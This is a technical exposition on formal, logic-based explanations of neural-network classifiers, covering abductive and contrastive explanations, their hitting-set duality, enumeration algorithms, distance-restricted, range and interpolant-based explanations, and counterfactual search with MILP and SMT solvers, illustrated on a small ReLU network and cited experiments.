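Finding a smallest contrastive explanation is easier than finding a smallest abductive one. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, treat the contrastive case as a single optimisation problem. The solver looks for an input in another class that keeps as many of the instance's feature values as possible, and the features that differ form the explanation. No comparable method is known for finding a smallest abductive explanation.

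### Hitting-set duality

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, meaning the minimal sets of features that include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The same is true with the two kinds swapped, so all the explanations of one kind determine all those of the other.

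The proof is short:

1. A set X is not sufficient exactly when the features outside X can change the decision.
2. The features outside X can change the decision exactly when they contain a contrastive explanation. If they can change it, we can shrink them to a minimal set that still does. Conversely, adding free features to a contrastive explanation never removes the input that changes the class.
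3. So X is sufficient exactly when no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside X, which means that X is a hitting set of the contrastive explanations.

The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the sets that can change the decision. The same proof, with "sufficient" and "can change the decision" exchanged, shows that the minimal sets that can change the decision are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

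In the running network, the smallest set that hits both {x2} and {x3} is {x2, x3}. Conversely, the smallest sets that hit {x2, x3} are {x2} and {x3}.

The admissions example has three abductive explanations: work experience and grade average; first application, passed exam and work experience; and first application, passed exam and grade average. The minimal hitting sets are all the pairs of these four features except first application and passed exam. So the applicant could lose the place if both features in any of these five pairs change, and we can list the pairs without running the classifier again.

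If the network assigns the same class to every input in the perturbation region, there are no contrastive explanations. The empty set is then the only abductive explanation, since no feature has to stay fixed.

The theorem adapts Raymond Reiter's 1987 result about diagnosing faulty systems. Suppose a machine's behaviour contradicts the assumption that all its components work. A conflict is a minimal set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set whose failure would remove the contradiction. Any diagnosis must include a component from every conflict. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* applies this to classifiers by treating statements such as "x2 = 0" as the components and a class other than c as the behaviour. Conflicts then become abductive explanations, and diagnoses become contrastive explanations.

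The algorithm for minimum abductive explanations already used half of this duality, since each requirement it collected was a weak contrastive explanation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), computing contrastive sets and then a smallest hitting set is often more efficient than searching for a minimum explanation directly.

With more than two classes, a contrastive explanation shows only that some other class is possible. To answer "why not class d?", a solver can look for minimal sets of features that can produce d. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't cover these sets. The proof still works if we replace "guarantees class c" with "rules out class d", so the minimal sets that can produce d are dual to the minimal sets that rule it out. Every abductive explanation contains a minimal set that rules out d, but it may also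 contain features needed only to rule out other classes.

### Enumerating the explanations

Duality makes it possible to list all explanations of both kinds in one loop. The version in Izza and Marques-Silva adapts MARCO, an algorithm for analysing contradictory constraints. It uses two solvers. A SAT solver chooses which features to fix and which to free, and a second solver checks whether the class can change under that choice. Each round has four steps:

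1. Choose a split into fixed and free features that obeys all the rules collected so far. If there is none, stop.
2. Check whether the class can change.
3. If it can, shrink the free set to a contrastive explanation. If it can't, shrink the fixed set to an abductive explanation.
4. Report the explanation and add a rule that blocks it. After a contrastive explanation, at least one of its features must stay fixed. After an abductive explanation, at least one of its features must be free.

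The order of the results depends on what the SAT solver chooses. One possible run on the running network is:

| Round | Fixed | Free | Can the class change? | Reported after shrinking | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x2, x3 | none | no | {x2, x3}, abductive | free x2 or x3 |
| 2 | x1, x3 | x2 | yes, (1, 1, 0) | {x2}, contrastive | fix x2 |
| 3 | x2 | x1, x3 | yes, (0, 0, 1) | {x3}, contrastive | fix x3 |
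| 4 | no split obeys all three rules | | | | |

In round 3, the solver finds an input that changes both x1 and x3. The class can still change with x1 set back to 1, so shrinking removes x1 and leaves {x3}.

The rules prevent the loop from reporting any explanation twice. The loop also finds every explanation. Suppose it stopped without reporting some abductive explanation X, and consider the split that fixes X and frees every other feature. X is minimal, so it contains no other abductive explanation, and the split obeys the rules from abductive explanations. By duality, X contains a feature of every contrastive explanation, so the split also obeys the rules from contrastive explanations. The SAT solver could therefore have chosen this split, and the loop would not have stopped. The argument for a missing contrastive explanation is the same.

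The algorithm takes one round for each explanation, plus a final round to find that no split is left. The number of explanations can be exponential. Ignatiev and colleagues ran a similar algorithm on tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees, and listed every explanation for every instance in six datasets. The figures are averages per instance.

| Dataset and prediction | Abductive | Contrastive | Solver calls | Seconds |
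|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
| German (credit risk) | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (spam) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |

Contrastive explanations were more numerous but tended to be smaller, and many had only one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them for that reason.

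These models had few features and no neural network among them. For image networks, Izza and Marques-Silva stopped after 100 contrastive explanations per image.

A partial list can still be informative. In another experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to tell real handwritten digits from ones generated by a neural network, and listed contrastive explanations starting with the smallest. For a real 6, many of the single-pixel explanations were at the edge of the image, far from the digit. Some generated images have grey pixels there, but real ones rarely do, and the model had learned this difference. SHAP had also given edge pixels high scores, but the scores didn't show that changing just one of those pixels could change the prediction from "real" to "fake".

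Across 100 images, about 40% of the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations were also among the same number of top SHAP pixels. Chance would give about 8%, but the two methods still differ on most pixels.

### Counterfactual inputs and adversarial examples

A contrastive explanation names features but gives no values for them. In the running example, {x3} doesn't show that x3 has to exceed 0.5. A counterfactual input such as (1, 0, 0.6) includes a value of x3 that changes the decision. Finding the closest such input is a separate optimisation problem. The features on which any counterfactual input differs from the instance form a weak contrastive explanation. If every feature has only two possible values, a contrastive explanation also determines the new values, because by minimality all its features have to change and each has only one other value.

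A contrastive explanation also doesn't guarantee that every change to its features will work. For example, raising x3 to 0.4 leaves the running instance in class 0. The explanation is also valid only if the other features stay as they are. Changing x2 to 1 works because x1 is 1, but if x1 falls to 0 at the same time, the ReLU receives 0 and the class doesn't change. An applicant who follows such advice over a year could be refused again if other circumstances change during that time. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues introduced conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which guarantee a different decision by also listing features that must keep their values.

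An adversarial example is an input close to the instance that the network classifies differently. The input behind a contrastive explanation, however, can be anywhere in the feature space, such as (1, 1, 0), which moves x2 across its entire range. If each feature may move by at most 0.3, changing x2 or x3 alone cannot change the class, but (1, 0.3, 0.3) is in class 1. Within that limit, the only contrastive explanation is {x2, x3}.

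In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that the features an adversarial example changes always form a weak contrastive explanation within the same distance limit. They also proved that duality holds within any such limit. A tool built to find adversarial examples can therefore compute explanations if it can keep chosen features fixed.

Izza and Marques-Silva used a complete neural-network verifier in this way. On one MNIST network, where each pixel could change by at most 0.08, the first adversarial example changed 59% of the pixels on average. Shrinking the set of changed pixels reduced it to 186 of 784, or 24%, and took nearly ten minutes per image with 30 parallel processes. An explanation of that size is hardly more readable than the adversarial example. Loosening the distance limit can make the smallest contrastive explanation smaller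 but never larger, because every input allowed before is still allowed.

### Explanations of a whole class

An earlier theorem about explanations and adversarial examples applies to whole classes instead of single instances. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation of a class as a prime implicant for that class, so its values don't have to come from any particular instance. The paper defines a counterexample as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different class, so a counterexample usually covers many inputs.

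For the Boolean version of the running classifier, where the class is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1 or x3 is 1, these are:

| Explanations of class 0 | Counterexamples to class 0 |
|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | x3 = 1 |
| x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |

The theorem is that every explanation of a class contradicts every counterexample to it on at least one feature. If some pair didn't, an input could match both, and the classifier would have to assign it two classes. In the table, "x1 = 0, x3 = 0" contradicts "x3 = 1" on x3 and "x1 = 1, x2 = 1" on x1. One can compute all the counterexamples from all the explanations, and vice versa.

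Copying the missing values from the instance into the counterexample closest to it gives an adversarial example. For (1, 0, 0), the counterexample "x3 = 1" gives (1, 0, 1). Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example here as the closest input with a different class, however far away that is.

They demonstrated the theorem on ReLU networks that distinguish a 5 from a 6 in images where every pixel is either black or white. For an image of a 5, they let 20 pixels vary and fixed the rest. If any one of the 20 was black, the network was guaranteed to classify the image as a 5, which gave 20 explanations of one pixel each. The only counterexample made all 20 white, and the network classified that image as a 6. The result for an image of a 6 with seven free pixels was similar, with the colours reversed. The example illustrates the theorem well, but we learn little from it about what makes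 the network classify images as a 5 in general, because nearly all of the image was fixed.

Huang and Marques-Silva note that the 2019 result doesn't readily apply to explanations of a single instance. Some explanations of a class, such as "x1 = 0, x3 = 0", don't match the instance (1, 0, 0). Also, "x1 = 1, x2 = 1" guarantees class 1 whatever x3 is, while the contrastive explanation {x2} only shows that class 1 is possible when x1 stays at 1 and x3 at 0. The 2020 theorem links sets of features that overlap, whereas the 2019 theorem links sets of values that contradict each other.

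### Relevant and necessary features

Because of duality, we can also use the contrastive explanations to determine which features are relevant (in some abductive explanation) and which are necessary (in all of them). Ignatiev and colleagues observe that the necessary features are exactly those that form a contrastive explanation on their own. The query that tests whether a feature is necessary searches for a contrastive explanation containing only that feature.

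A feature is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one, so relevance is the same for both kinds of explanation. Suppose feature i is in an abductive explanation X. Since X is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, removing i leaves a set that shares no feature with at least one of them, and that contrastive explanation must contain i. The same argument with the two kinds of explanation swapped proves the converse.

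Enumerating explanations can often settle these questions before the list is complete. A feature is relevant if at least one explanation of either kind contains it, and it isn't necessary if at least one abductive explanation omits it. Proving a feature irrelevant by enumeration requires the complete list, which may be infeasible to compute. Marques-Silva reports more targeted algorithms for deciding relevance and necessity.

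Izza and Marques-Silva mention checking whether a sensitive feature can occur in an explanation. If an applicant's sex is necessary, for example, changing it alone can reverse the decision, which is strong evidence that the model discriminates. If it is relevant but not necessary, changing it can help reverse the decision only when other features change too.

A feature that is irrelevant for one applicant can still change the decision for another. In the running network, x1 is irrelevant for (1, 0, 0). For (1, 0.7, 0), the score is 0.2 and the class is 1, and lowering x1 to 0 changes the class to 0. So x1 is necessary for the second input, and an auditor who checked only the first would miss this.

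## How far the guarantee reaches

The abductive explanations described so far fix some features at the instance's exact values and let the others take any value in their range. Researchers have changed both of these choices, and some have defined explanations that don't depend on a particular instance.

### Limiting how far features can move

The simplest change is a limit on distance. Huang and Marques-Silva define distance-restricted explanations by counting only inputs within a chosen distance ε of the instance. The rest of the definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations stays the same. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the running network gives three different answers for the instance (1, 0, 0):

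| ε | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | the empty set | none |
| above 0.25, up to 0.5 | {x2} and {x3} | {x2, x3} |
| above 0.5 | {x2, x3} | {x2} and {x3} |

Within distance ε, the highest possible score is 2ε − 0.5, which the network reaches at x1 = 1, x2 = ε and x3 = ε. For ε = 0.2 this is below 0, so no feature has to be fixed and the explanation is empty. An empty explanation means that there is no adversarial example within that distance. For ε = 0.3 the class can change only if x2 and x3 both rise. Holding either one at 0 prevents this, so each is an abductive explanation by itself. For ε = 1 the distance limit excludes no inputs, so the explanations are the same as the unrestricted ones. The sets of features that were abductive explanations at ε = 0.3 are now contrastive, and vice versa.

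A larger ε only adds inputs, so a set that is sufficient at one distance is sufficient at every smaller distance. The smallest abductive explanation can therefore grow but never shrink as ε increases. The number of abductive explanations, however, can fall. The running network has two at ε = 0.3 and only one at ε = 1, which contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's remark that the number never falls as the distance grows.

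The distance measure matters too. Suppose ε limits the sum of all the changes instead of the largest one. The class then can't change until ε exceeds 0.5, and beyond that either x2 or x3 alone can change it. The abductive explanation therefore goes directly from the empty set to {x2, x3}.

The usual reason for limiting the distance is that unrestricted explanations have to cover unrealistic inputs, such as the images resembling static that helped make the digit explanations so large. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that contrastive explanations are also suspect when unrealistic inputs are allowed, because the input that changes the decision may be meaningless.

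The explanation depends on ε, which somebody has to choose. In the table, one decision by one network has three different explanations, and neither the network nor the instance gives a reason to prefer one. A developer who wants short explanations can reduce ε until they are empty. Using a single ε also assumes that the features share a scale, which is reasonable for pixels but not for age and cholesterol. An input can also be close to the instance and still be unrealistic. For example, no camera would take an image whose pixels have all shifted independently by a few percent. A distance limit is easiest to defend when it comes from outside the model, such as from the known error of a sensor.

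### Excluding impossible inputs

A more direct remedy is to add constraints that rule out impossible inputs. Suppose that in the running example x3 never exceeds x2. If we add the constraint x3 ≤ x2, fixing x2 = 0 also forces x3 to be 0, so the abductive explanation shrinks from {x2, x3} to {x2}.

Yu and colleagues extract such constraints from the training data. Their method removes the class column, picks one value of one feature, such as "married", and treats it as the class to predict. A MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many optional constraints as it can, then lists minimal if-then rules that predict this value without error in the data. The method repeats this for the other values and features, and blocks logically equivalent rules. It stops at a limit the user sets, because long rules and rules that apply to few people hardly ever shorten an explanation.

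Their example uses a simplified census dataset and a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. For one married man, the only abductive explanation consists of education, marital status, occupation and relationship, whose value is "husband". In the data, every husband is married. Taking this rule into account makes marital status redundant, so the explanation needs only the other three features. The rule also affects contrastive explanations. Without it, changing marital status alone could change the prediction, but this would produce an unmarried husband, which the rule excludes.

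The guarantee now holds only where the rules are true. Yu and colleagues print six rows of the data as an illustration, and in those rows both people who dropped out of school are men. The rule "if dropout, then male" is therefore accurate for the excerpt but false in general. A full dataset would remove this rule, but any dataset can lack rarer combinations, and the guarantee fails for people who have those missing combinations. The method reports which rules each explanation relied on, so a person can reject the bad ones.

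Correct constraints can mislead in another way. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 exactly when its first feature is 0, and never uses its second. Suppose the second feature is always 1 when the first is 1. Then "the second feature is 0" is an abductive explanation for the instance (0, 0), because it implies that the first is 0 too. The guarantee holds for every input the constraint allows, but the explanation names a feature that the classifier ignores. They rule it out by preferring explanations that cover more inputs, since "the first feature is 0" also covers (0, 1).

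Such comparisons make explanations much harder to compute, so Cooper and Amgoud also propose checking only a sample of the possible inputs, such as a dataset. This greatly reduces the worst-case complexity, but the guarantee then covers only the sample, and explanations of different decisions may no longer be consistent with one another.

### Accepting a small chance of error

Probabilistic explanations keep the unlikely inputs but give them little weight. As with anchors, a set of features only has to keep the class the same with at least some chosen probability. If the features of the running network are independent and uniform, the probabilities of class 0 include these:

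| Fixed at the instance's values | Probability of class 0 |
|---|---|
| none | 35.4% |
| x3 | 87.5% |
| x1, x3 | 50% |
| x2, x3 | 100% |

With the 85% threshold from the anchor example, x3 alone is enough. But also fixing x1 lowers the probability to 50%, because x1 = 1 is the value that most favours class 1. Adding a feature can therefore make a sufficient set insufficient, which never happens with strict guarantees.

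This breaks the deletion algorithm. In the order x2, x3, x1, it first tries to free x2, finds a probability of 50%, and keeps x2. It keeps x3 for the same reason and then frees x1. The result is {x2, x3}, although x3 alone would have been enough.

The probabilities also depend on the distribution of the features, and Yu and colleagues object to assuming that features are independent and uniform. A realistic distribution would meet their objection, but it has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate carry over to the explanation. Methods exist for several families of classifiers, but Huang and Marques-Silva think it unlikely that any will scale to deep networks.

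### Ranges in place of exact values

Letting each fixed feature take a set of values, instead of a single value, widens the guarantee. The result is called an inflated explanation. The original method for computing one starts from an abductive explanation and takes its features one at a time. It raises the feature's upper bound by a small step, checks with the solver that the class can't change, and repeats until the check fails. Then it lowers the lower bound in the same way. Small steps require many solver calls, but with large steps the method may stop well short of the true limit.

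Rocha Filho and colleagues replace the steps with one optimisation problem per bound. Their method, Onestep, looks for the nearest value of the feature at which the class can change and puts the bound just short of it. On the running network, starting from {x2, x3}, it works like this:

1. With x3 = 0 and x1 free, the class can change once x2 exceeds 0.5, so x2 gets the range 0 to 0.5.
2. With x2 anywhere in that range, any x3 above 0 can change the class, so x3 stays at exactly 0.

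The first feature has used up all the room. A second method, Twostep, prevents this by first giving each feature only part of its possible range, say half, and then expanding the ranges in a second pass. In the example, x2 first gets 0 to 0.25 and x3 gets 0 to 0.125. The second pass raises x2's upper limit to 0.375 and leaves x3's range unchanged.

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 small datasets, using linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. They counted how many samples in the dataset each explanation covered. For the networks, the largest percentage gain was on a dataset of glass types, where the average rose by 72.6%, from 1.46 to 2.52 samples out of 214. On a banknote dataset with four features, the average rose from 25 to 34 out of 1,372. On all five datasets with 13 or more features, the average explanation covered at most 1.07 samples with either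 method, so it covered almost nothing except the instance itself. The extra pass increased computing time by a factor of up to two and a half, to about 5 seconds instead of 2 in the slowest case. The baseline was Onestep, and the experiments didn't include the original stepwise method.

Ranges also can't always cover every input that gets the same answer, however well they are optimised, because they can only describe rectangles. When x1 is 1, the network in the running example predicts class 0 exactly when x2 + x3 ≤ 0.5, and these inputs form a triangle. The largest rectangle that fits inside it, with both features between 0 and 0.25, covers half of its area. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues point out in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that it isn't clear what the best set of ranges would be, because widening the range for one feature usually means narrowing it for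 another.

### Reading a region off a proof

Craig interpolation, a technique that engineers already use to verify hardware and software, can produce explanations with slanted edges. Suppose two formulas A and B contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a third formula I with three properties:

- A implies I
- I and B contradict each other
- I contains only variables that occur in both A and B

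For an explanation, let A be the instance, "x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0", and let B be the network's constraints together with s > 0. A and B contradict each other because the instance is in class 0. The only variables they share are the input features, so the interpolant I is a statement about inputs. The instance satisfies I because A implies I, and no input that satisfies I can be in class 1 because I contradicts B. An interpolant therefore describes a region around the instance in which the class is guaranteed.

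The solver gets the interpolant from its proof that A and B are incompatible. By Farkas' lemma, when linear inequalities contradict one another, we can multiply each by a non-negative number and add them so that the variables cancel and leave a false statement, such as 1.5 < 1. Adding only the inequalities from A, with the same multipliers, gives an inequality that the instance satisfies and that contradicts B.

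In the running network, the proof has one case for each of the ReLU's linear rules.

| Case | From the network and s > 0 | From the instance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU passes its input on | x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5 | x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 |
| ReLU is off | x3 > 0.5 | x3 ≤ 0 |

Taking the instance's part in both cases gives the interpolant "x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 and x3 ≤ 0". An input must satisfy both inequalities because class 1 must be impossible in both cases. The interpolant already covers more than the instance, because in the first case the proof uses only the sum of x1, x2 and x3, not their separate values.

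We can also negate the network's part, which gives "x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1.5 and x3 ≤ 0.5". This statement is weaker, so it covers more inputs. Here it is exactly the condition for class 0, which we have recovered from one instance and one proof.

That works so neatly only because the network is tiny and its class 0 region is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Linear inequalities joined by "and" always describe a convex region. The class 1 region isn't convex, because its inputs have either x3 > 0.5 or a sum above 1.5, so an interpolant of this form for an instance in class 1 would cover only part of the class.

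### Experiments with Space Explanations

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, use the term "space explanation" for any formula about the inputs that guarantees a class. Abductive explanations, ranges and distance-restricted explanations are all special cases. They built a tool that computes interpolants with an SMT solver and tested it on three networks. One predicted the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, with a single hidden layer of 50 units. These are the averages for its 303 samples:

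| Method | Features no longer held at one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Ranges, from the abductive explanation | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant, from the instance | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolant, from the ranges | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

Interpolation is fast because it takes one query, whereas deletion takes one per feature. On a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 200 hidden units, computing an interpolant took about 10 seconds.

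Labbaf and colleagues consistently found that the interpolants and the ranges each covered inputs that the other missed, so the interpolants were not simply better. Starting the interpolation from the ranges avoids this problem, because the resulting region always contains the ranges.

The results also depend heavily on the interpolation algorithm. The most conservative of the five tested left every feature at its original value on all three datasets, so it explained nothing. The most permissive produced formulas with an average of 67,331 terms for the digits, compared with 209 for the other three.

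To see what the formulas showed about the heart-attack network, Labbaf and colleagues picked pairs of features, fixed the other 11, and plotted the resulting region. The plots followed the network's decision boundary closely, even where it was not straight. In one plot, the network predicted high risk for higher age combined with lower blood pressure. The researchers write that some of the relations resemble real-world phenomena, but this one is odd, since high blood pressure is a standard risk factor for heart attacks. The plot is still correct about the network, and an odd relation may be more useful to find than an expected one, but it is not evidence about patients.

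### Following the instance through a deeper network

Interpolation scales well with the number of inputs but poorly with the number of layers. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, report that the 2025 method never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. Each extra layer adds ReLUs, and the solver may have to consider both linear rules for each one.

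Their solution uses the fact that every ReLU follows a known rule at the instance. They tried three ways of exploiting this:

- Guide-all makes the solver try the instance's rule first for every ReLU, but still allows the other one.
- Fix-all allows only the instance's rule, and adds the condition for that rule to the explanation.
- Hybrid first finds an adversarial example close to the instance. It fixes only the ReLUs that follow the same rule at both inputs, on the assumption that the others matter for the decision.

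Fixing a ReLU preserves the guarantee because the explanation includes the condition that keeps the ReLU in its fixed state. In the running network, the ReLU is off at (1, 0, 0) and stays off as long as x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The score is then x3 − 0.5, so Fix-all can return "x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≤ 0.5", which guarantees class 0 in the original network too. This region is smaller than the one we found without fixing anything, which also allowed x1 + x2 to reach 1.5 when x3 is 0. The ReLU's input is exactly 0 at the instance, so a small change can switch it on. Kolárik and colleagues suggest leaving such ReLUs free.

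In experiments, Fix-all gained generality in larger networks, although one would expect it to lose generality there as well. The researchers compared explanations for heart-attack networks with one to four layers, using one of the more cautious interpolation algorithms. Every Guide-all explanation lay inside the corresponding Fix-all explanation, and so did 98% of the Hybrid ones. The researchers suggest that the region in which the ReLUs keep their rules is still large, and that the simpler problem inside it lets the interpolation generalise further. With more generous algorithms the comparison was often inconclusive, so the result may not hold for interpolation in general.

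The main gain was in network depth. Kolárik and colleagues explained 100 samples from each of five datasets, using networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units for images and up to 8 for medical data, and allowed 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Fix-all was the fastest method on the medical data and on photographs of traffic signs, but it ran out of time on deeper networks for digits and for small colour photographs. Hybrid was usually the best or second best. VeriX, which computes abductive explanations with a neural-network verifier, was much slower than their methods on images and slightly faster on the heart-attack data, which has only 13 features to test.

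### Rules for a whole class

The definition of a space explanation doesn't depend on an instance, which only serves as a starting point for the interpolation. If two formulas guarantee the same class, so does their disjunction (one or the other). In principle, one can therefore keep adding formulas from new instances until they cover the class, but this process is unlikely to finish for a network of realistic size.

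Compilation reaches a complete description by another route, for networks whose inputs and units take only two values. Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, turn such a network into a decision diagram like the ones that Shih and colleagues had built for Bayesian classifiers. The Boolean version of the running classifier needs only three tests:

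1. If x3 is 1, the class is 1. Otherwise, test x1.
2. If x1 is 0, the class is 0. Otherwise, test x2.
3. The class is the value of x2.

Once the diagram exists, many questions about the network become easy to answer. For example, we can count the inputs in class 1 by adding up the branches that lead there, which gives four inputs with x3 = 1 and one with x3 = 0, or five of the eight. Shi and colleagues also use diagrams to compute how many input values one has to flip to change the class, averaged over all inputs. In the example this average is 1.125, because every input needs one flip except (1, 1, 1), which needs two. They applied this to networks trained on the same handwritten digits and found that two networks could both be highly accurate but differ greatly in robustness. No set of explanations for single images could have established an average over all possible images, although most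 of those images look like static.

The size of the diagram limits what can be compiled. For a single unit with whole-number weights, the diagram tests the inputs one by one and records only the weighted sum so far, so its size grows with the number of inputs and the size of the weights. The diagram for a whole network, built by combining those of its units, has no such bound and can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Compilation has therefore remained a method for small binary networks. It also doesn't carry over directly to ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, because there is no finite list of possible inputs to sort into branches.

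### Can anyone read the result?

Widening the guarantee makes explanations less readable. A set of 51 inequalities that each combine 13 medical measurements is much harder to understand than "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0". For the deeper networks, Kolárik and colleagues report formulas of tens or even hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a VeriX explanation. A formula that large may be correct, but it hardly explains anything to a person without further processing.

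Removing unnecessary inequalities shortens the formula, which then covers at least as many inputs because each inequality was a restriction. On the heart-attack network, Labbaf and colleagues went from 51 terms to fewer than four for one interpolation algorithm. But the average time rose from 0.04 to nearly 17 seconds, and on their two larger networks this full reduction didn't finish within two hours for 50 samples.

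Another option is to draw the region, normally by plotting two features and using a slice or a projection to handle the rest. A slice holds the other features at the instance's values. A projection shows every pair of values that occurs anywhere in the region. The two can look very different. For the region "x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1.5 and x3 ≤ 0.5", plotted with x2 against x3, the slice at x1 = 1 is the triangle x2 + x3 ≤ 0.5. The projection is the whole rectangle up to x2 = 1 and x3 = 0.5, because all of those pairs are safe when x1 is 0. Someone with x1 = 1 who relied on the projection could end up at (1, 1, 0.5), which is in class 1.

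*Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses classical geometry to extract something simple from the region instead of showing all of it, with examples from medicine and image classification. According to the survey by Kolárik and colleagues, this can be the longest line segment that fits inside the region, an important linear relation between features, or the point closest to zero. In an image, zero means black, so the point closest to zero is the darkest version of the picture, by this measure, that the explanation still covers. The explanation allows the pixels that turned much darker to vary a great deal, and allows little change in those that stayed light.

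For digits, the result looks like a faint version of the original, with the strokes still visible. Computing it takes a few seconds, even from a very large formula. The interpolation algorithms that produce smaller regions gave cleaner pictures than those that produce larger regions, whose darkest points are fuzzier, so the most general explanation was not the most readable.

These extracts keep the guarantee, since every point in the region has the same class, but they lose most of the generality that made the region worth computing. A single dark image doesn't show which pixels may vary together, and the main argument for using interpolants instead of ranges was that they capture such relations between features. Labbaf and colleagues cite plots, coverage and formula sizes to support their claim that their explanations are more meaningful than earlier ones. They did not test whether a doctor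 understands the network better from such a plot than from a list of ranges.

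## The nearest input with a different decision

Regions and rules describe where a decision stays the same. Someone who wants a different decision needs a counterfactual, which is an input that gets that decision and so provides specific values to aim for. Most methods look for the counterfactual nearest to the instance, on the assumption that a small change is easier to understand and make.

### How the distance decides the answer

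Let v be the instance, c its class and d some measure of distance. The nearest counterfactual input is the solution to this problem:

minimise d(x, v) over all inputs x that the network puts in a class other than c.

With more than two classes, one can require a particular class instead.

In the running example, the instance is (1, 0, 0). Its x1 is already at the maximum, and lowering x1 cannot raise the score. With x1 at 1, the score is x2 + x3 − 0.5, so the class changes once x2 and x3 add up to more than 0.5. Many inputs satisfy this, and which one is nearest depends on the distance measure.

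| Distance | What it measures | Smallest value | Nearest counterfactual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed features | 1 | x2 or x3 alone, at any value above 0.5 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.5 | any split of 0.5 between x2 and x3 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.35 | 0.25 on each |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.25 | 0.25 on each |

Except for L0, these values are limits that no input reaches, because a score of exactly 0 still means class 0. A solver therefore needs a small margin, such as s ≥ 0.001, which makes the smallest L1 distance 0.501.

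The features that change in an L0 solution form a smallest contrastive explanation. But L0 puts no limit on the size of a change, so (1, 0, 1) is as near as (1, 0, 0.501).

Real features also need a common scale. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) divides each numerical change by the feature's range and counts any change of category as 1. A new occupation then counts as much as moving from the lowest income to the highest. One very high income in the data widens the range and makes everyone else's income changes count for less. How much each change should count is a judgement about people's lives that can't be derived from the network.

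### Two ways to use a solver

A MILP solver can minimise the distance directly, subject to the network's constraints and s ≥ 0.001. Absolute values aren't linear, so for L1 we add a variable dᵢ for each feature, with dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − vᵢ and dᵢ ≥ vᵢ − xᵢ, and minimise the sum of the dᵢ. L∞ needs only one such variable, shared by all the features. L0 needs a binary variable for each feature that must be 1 if the feature changes.

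For L∞ on the running network, the solver compares the two cases of the ReLU. If the ReLU is off, only x3 contributes to the score, and x3 must exceed 0.5. If the ReLU passes its input on, x2 and x3 both contribute, and just over 0.25 on each is enough. The second case gives the closer input, and because the solver has covered both cases, it has proved that no closer input has a different decision.

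An SMT solver only reports whether constraints are satisfiable. MACE, the method of Karimi and colleagues, therefore adds the constraint "the distance is at most δ" and runs a binary search on δ. For L∞ on the running network, it begins like this:

| Query | δ | Answer | The smallest distance is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | satisfiable | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | unsatisfiable | 0.25 and 0.5 |
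| 3 | 0.375 | satisfiable | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | satisfiable | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

Each query halves the interval, so 10 queries narrow it to less than 0.001. MACE returns a counterfactual input and a proven lower bound on the distance from the original input to any other counterfactual. It is called model-agnostic because it works for decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks, but unlike LIME, it needs access to the model's internals.

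Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 people from each of three datasets: Adult (income), Credit (loan default) and COMPAS (reoffending). MACE found a counterfactual input for every person, as an exact method must if one exists and the solver finishes. Some of the other methods often failed. For example, Actionable Recourse, a MILP method for linear models, found an acceptable answer for only 18% of the Adult sample under L1, because it couldn't guarantee valid values for every type of feature.

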